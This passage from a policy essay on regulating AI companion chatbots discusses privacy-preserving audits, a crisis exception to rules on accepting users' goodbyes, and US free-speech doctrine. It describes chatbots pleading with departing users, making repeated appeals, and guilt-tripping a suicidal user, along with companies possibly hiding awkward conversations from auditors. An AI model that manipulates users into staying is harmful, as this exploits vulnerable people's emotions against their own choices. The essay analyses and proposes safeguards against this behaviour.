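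The privacy risk is high because people tell chatbots things that a social network would have to infer. Belli mentions medical information and people's deepest secrets. Removing names doesn't help much when a conversation describes someone's illness, employer and divorce.

An auditor could reduce this loss of privacy by sending the grading software to the company instead of collecting the conversations. The company would run it on a random sample and return only the number of goodbyes, failures and repeated appeals. To check that the company had not left out awkward conversations, the auditor could run secret accounts and see whether their failures appeared in the totals. People would then read only a few transcripts, from users who had agreed. This wouldn't protect users from the company, which can already read the conversations. Regular audits could also give it an excuse to keep them longer,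 so a standard should require the company to delete them once the counting is done.

Short scripted tests should come first because they expose nobody's secrets. An authority could examine real conversations only when a service has many users or many complaints, or when its scripted results look suspiciously good.

### When a goodbye is an emergency

Fixed rules could also block a message that might save a life. The release clause and the ban on repeated appeals would both stop a chatbot from urging a suicidal user to stay in the conversation while they call a crisis line, even if it needed to ask more than once.

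The standard therefore needs an exception for signs of danger, and testers should check it with separate scripts in which accepting the goodbye without offering help counts as a failure. The exception should cover urging the user to contact a person or an emergency service and staying in the conversation while they do, but not telling a suicidal user how lonely the chatbot will be.

Companies could abuse the exception for users in danger, and honest mistakes would be common. Suppose that one goodbye in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and that a chatbot correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 goodbyes, it would send its crisis message to 90 people in danger and 999 who were not. Those false alarms are acceptable if the message is short and easy to dismiss, but much less so if the chatbot argues with all 999 people. So the chatbot should persist only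 when the signs are strong, and companies should report how often they use the exception.

CERRE is concerned that intrusive rules on addictive design could push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. An AI companion that answered every goodbye with a legal notice might well have that effect, but users would have little reason to leave one that met the standard with a warm "goodnight".

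### Free speech in the United States

An American company could argue that rules about what its chatbot writes violate its First Amendment right to free speech. Courts are generally most suspicious of rules that depend on the content of a message, such as "do not ask the user to stay." Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), advertising gets less protection, and misleading advertising gets none. This makes the clauses on offers and paid recommendations easier to defend. It helps less with the release clause, because a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay five more minutes is not obviously proposing a sale.

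Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech is also disputed. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that it was.

The disclosure clause probably has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and "the seller pays us for this recommendation" seems to qualify. The equal-effort clause mostly regulates a procedure, so a court might treat it like a rule about cancellation buttons.

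*Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) is a useful precedent for the ban on repeated appeals. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them material they considered sexually provocative. It reasoned that nobody has a right to press their ideas on an unwilling recipient. A user who has already said no is in a similar position, although, unlike the householder, someone who opens a companion app has invited the conversation.

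The release clause is the most open to challenge because it prohibits even one "Leaving already?" before the user has refused anything. A cautious legislator could drop it and keep the ban on repeated appeals. Alternatively, the law could let users tell the chatbot once, in their settings or in conversation, that their goodbyes are final. It would then enforce the user's instruction, much as the postal law did, but it would protect only people who had thought to give one.
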